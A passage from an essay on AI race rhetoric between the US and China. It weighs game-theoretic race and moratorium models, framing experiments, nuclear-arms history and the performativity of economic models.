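Rhetoric can also change what leaders think they stand to win or lose. If W is 0.7, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium once the cost reaches about 0.8, rather than 1.6 when W is 1. A government that puts the cost at 1.2 could keep to a joint pause if it thinks W is 0.7, but not if it comes to believe, from speeches about global dominance, that the winner takes everything (W = 1). In the baseline model, where each set of conditions leads to one safety level, talk can matter only by changing the perceived stakes in this way, which means raising e, the enmity between teams.

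Some American officials seem to have settled this question already. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about military AI, not superintelligence, but someone who applied the same judgement to superintelligence would put C low, perhaps low enough for racing to be the only equilibrium. Reassuring such a person about China's intentions would achieve nothing, but an argument about how likely the technology is to go wrong, and how badly, might work.

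The paper on the moratorium model argues that governments now see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once did. Part of its evidence is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share the results of safety tests, and the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. But President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in 2025. If the order is evidence of growing concern, its repeal should count as evidence against it.

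Talk of an AI race can do harm at home even if no foreign government hears it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, holds that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies using the race to argue against regulation, and calls the result the Regulation Sacrifice. In 2024, for example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

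It is hard to tell how much such campaigns achieve. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Where the argument does succeed, it weakens the rules, so every lab they would have covered can race with fewer constraints. This isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because it happens whether or not China does anything.

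### The payoff that divides two models

The analysis by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the moratorium model both allow for a prisoner's dilemma and for a stag hunt. They differ on whether a large enough danger could make racing irrational whatever the rival does. In the RAND model, no danger is large enough to do this. With the payoffs used earlier (100 for coming first, 20 for second), a country whose rival accelerates gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 10,000. In the moratorium model, a country should pause even against a racing rival once the loss exceeds about 8.9 times the prize.

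The difference comes from the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races. In the RAND model, one accelerating country causes the entire shared loss, so the other country's restraint protects nobody. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. Because this reduction is small, C has to be very large before the reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning.

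This depends on an odd feature of the moratorium model. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and if both states pause, one of them still builds it safely, so "pause" means something closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a moratorium. Suppose instead that a state that pauses builds nothing. If both pause, each gets 0. If one pauses and the other races, the racer is certain to win, and the pausing state faces the full 15% risk. When the rival races, racing is then better than pausing by 0.425 at every value of C, just as it is always better by 16 in the RAND model. Mutual pausing is still an equilibrium, but only if C is above about 5.7.

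So no level of danger makes a strict moratorium self-enforcing. It can hold only while each side expects the other to comply, so race talk threatens it more than the published model implies. A state that slows down but stays in the race has a better chance of doing some good by acting alone. Which version is more accurate depends on whether a careful project could ever beat a careless one, and nobody knows how often it would.

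### What a name changed in the laboratory

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students at Stanford play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. They told some players it was called the Wall Street Game and others it was called the Community Game. The rules and payoffs were the same. About a third of players cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Dormitory advisers had picked students they thought especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but their picks hardly predicted how the students played.

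This doesn't contradict the claim that words cannot matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because the game was a prisoner's dilemma only in its money payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a player would give up 2 to avoid feeling bad about cheating a cooperator, then cheating one is worth only 2 to that player, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. For that player the game is a stag hunt, so a name that changes what players expect of each other can change what they do.

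In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested whether a game's name changes what players expect of each other or makes them want to cooperate. They found more cooperation in a Community Game than in an otherwise identical Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have done so in these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the names worked by helping players guess what the other would do.

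For AI, this suggests that race talk matters most when rivals cannot see each other's choices. Labs and states that could monitor one another's training runs would have less need to guess what their rivals are doing, so inspection might help more than avoiding race talk, and it would also make such talk less dangerous.

The result may not apply to governments. The students played for pocket money and had no advisers, intelligence agencies or history with each other. Both players in a pair also heard the same name for the game from the same experimenter. The US and Chinese governments don't share a name for what they are doing, and a label that only one side uses does little to help them coordinate, though it may still lead that side to expect the other not to cooperate.

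Researchers could test the effect in a setting closer to AI by repeating the two-player game of Fernández Domingos and Han, who told all players in the instructions that they were in a race. Half of the pairs could play the same game under a name such as "joint project". If the new name lowered the share of Unsafe first moves from 56% to 46%, a study with about 390 people in each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

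### Two weapons programmes built on mistaken fears

Fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. The fear was reasonable, since scientists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938 and Germany had started a uranium project. But in late 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were years behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, the only scientist known to have done so on grounds of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

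A mistaken belief about Germany started the American atomic bomb programme. Germany never sped up, so the belief was not self-fulfilling, but the programme continued after the belief was abandoned. By 1945 the United States was at war with Japan, had spent close to $2 billion and had begun to think about the Soviet Union. If American AI development is similar, proof that China isn't racing would not slow it much, because the labs would still have customers and investors to satisfy and each other to compete with.

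Mateusz, in a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, blames the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan for the Soviet arsenal. That is closer to the AI claim, since one side's programme prompted the other's. But the Soviet Union responded to more than rhetoric. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and took the silence as a sign of secret work. Spies later supplied details of the bomb, and Stalin made his own project a priority after Hiroshima. The secrecy itself made Flerov suspicious, so a government can't rely on silence alone to avoid alarming a rival.

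The missile gap, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, fits Merton's definition better. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting of missiles he didn't have, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. His administration learned in 1961 that the belief was false but kept building missiles, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000. The Soviet Union then expanded its own forces, and the gap had become real by 1970, when the Soviets had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

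Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, blamed the nuclear build-up on an action-reaction process. He said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. That supports the self-fulfilling account, though McNamara was explaining his own decisions. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to build. It had been forced to withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and its armed forces wanted more weapons for themselves.

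One way to test whether a false belief is causing a race is to see whether the race stops when someone corrects the belief. In both of these cases the building went on. But in the missile gap, satellite photographs could correct only American leaders' beliefs about the present. They could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but not how many it would have in 1967. Similarly, evidence that China isn't racing to build AI today does little to reassure someone who worries about what it would do if the United States slowed down.

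### The case for treating the rivalry as real

Defenders of the race framing can accept all of this and reply that the rivalry would exist whatever people called it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that competition is plainly under way, because China wants to surpass the United States and the United States now sees a need to respond. A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambitions. Arbel and Tokson likewise expect normal competition to continue without the metaphor.

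The timing also supports the defenders' case. American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, after Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The rhetoric exaggerated that plan but had some basis in it.

CEPA also claims that neither side will compromise or enter security negotiations, which looks too strong. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI in 2026. Countries can compete hard over a technology and still negotiate about its dangers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

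A more serious worry is that a country that wrongly denies the race will be left vulnerable. An economist would weigh this by comparing the losses from wrongly trusting a rival and wrongly distrusting one. In the moratorium model, when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, a state that pauses because it trusts a rival that is in fact racing loses 0.19 compared with racing. A state that races because it distrusts a rival that is in fact pausing loses only 0.05 compared with pausing. When the harm is set at 5, misplaced trust becomes the smaller mistake, with a loss of 0.11 compared with 0.42 for misplaced distrust. Disagreements about how to talk about China may therefore be disagreements about how dangerous AI is.

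The comparison also depends on how much it matters to come second. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but coming second or even fourth mattered less in the Cold War. Someone who expects a war soon has more reason to call AI a race than someone who expects decades of wary coexistence.

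Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead makes safety easier, because the leader can use part of it for alignment work. This is a good argument for having a lead, and in the baseline model, too, a large lead allows more caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the argument depends on the leader choosing to use the lead that way, and on China letting the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking. The argument also gives little guidance on how to get the lead without making the rival hurry.

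Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, proposed a different metaphor in Time in 2023, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint otherwise and would be less careful. The people in this picture are still rivals, but moving fastest is no longer how to win. The metaphor suits a world in which C is very high. If the danger is low, it is as misleading as the race metaphor would be when the danger is high.

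### Whether the models themselves change behaviour

Race models might also help produce the behaviour they describe. Sociologists call this performativity. The best-known example comes from Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a history of financial economics. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices differed substantially from those the new Black-Scholes formula implied. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated with the formula, and over the following years actual prices moved closer to the calculated ones. After the 1987 stock market crash, the two diverged again. MacKenzie calls it counterperformativity when using a model makes the world less like the model.

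Labs can't use a race model to calculate their safety level, because nobody has measured µ or e. If race models influence anyone, they probably do so less directly. *Economics Language and Assumptions* (Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton, 2005) argues that theories can fulfil themselves through the institutions people design, the norms they adopt and the language they use. For example, a government convinced that it is in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to pay for inspectors. Without inspectors, neither side can see the other's restraint, so both race. *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (Felin and Foss, 2009) replies that reality limits this process, because a false theory tends to fail when people act on it. This limit is less reassuring for an AI race than for most markets, because two states that wrongly believe they must race may never learn that the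 other would have stopped.

Warning about a race can also make one less likely. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. This resembles the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended. If such a promise were ever kept, the model would look wrong because people had acted on the warning.

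However, the charter doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from a model, because anyone can see that races encourage haste. It is also weak evidence when an executive or a journalist says "prisoner's dilemma", since the phrase may only be a way to justify a decision made for other reasons. A document written before a decision would be better evidence if it relied on a result few people would reach unaided, such as the baseline model's finding that rivals can be safer when they know less about each other. If a government restricted the publication of test scores and its internal papers cited that finding, the model would very likely have influenced the decision.

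An experiment could test whether models can change officials' minds. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read a briefing based on either the RAND model or the moratorium model, then ask how much they would spend on verifying an agreement with China. With 63 officials in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A difference would show that the choice of model can influence advice, but showing that the advice had influenced a government would require the documents.
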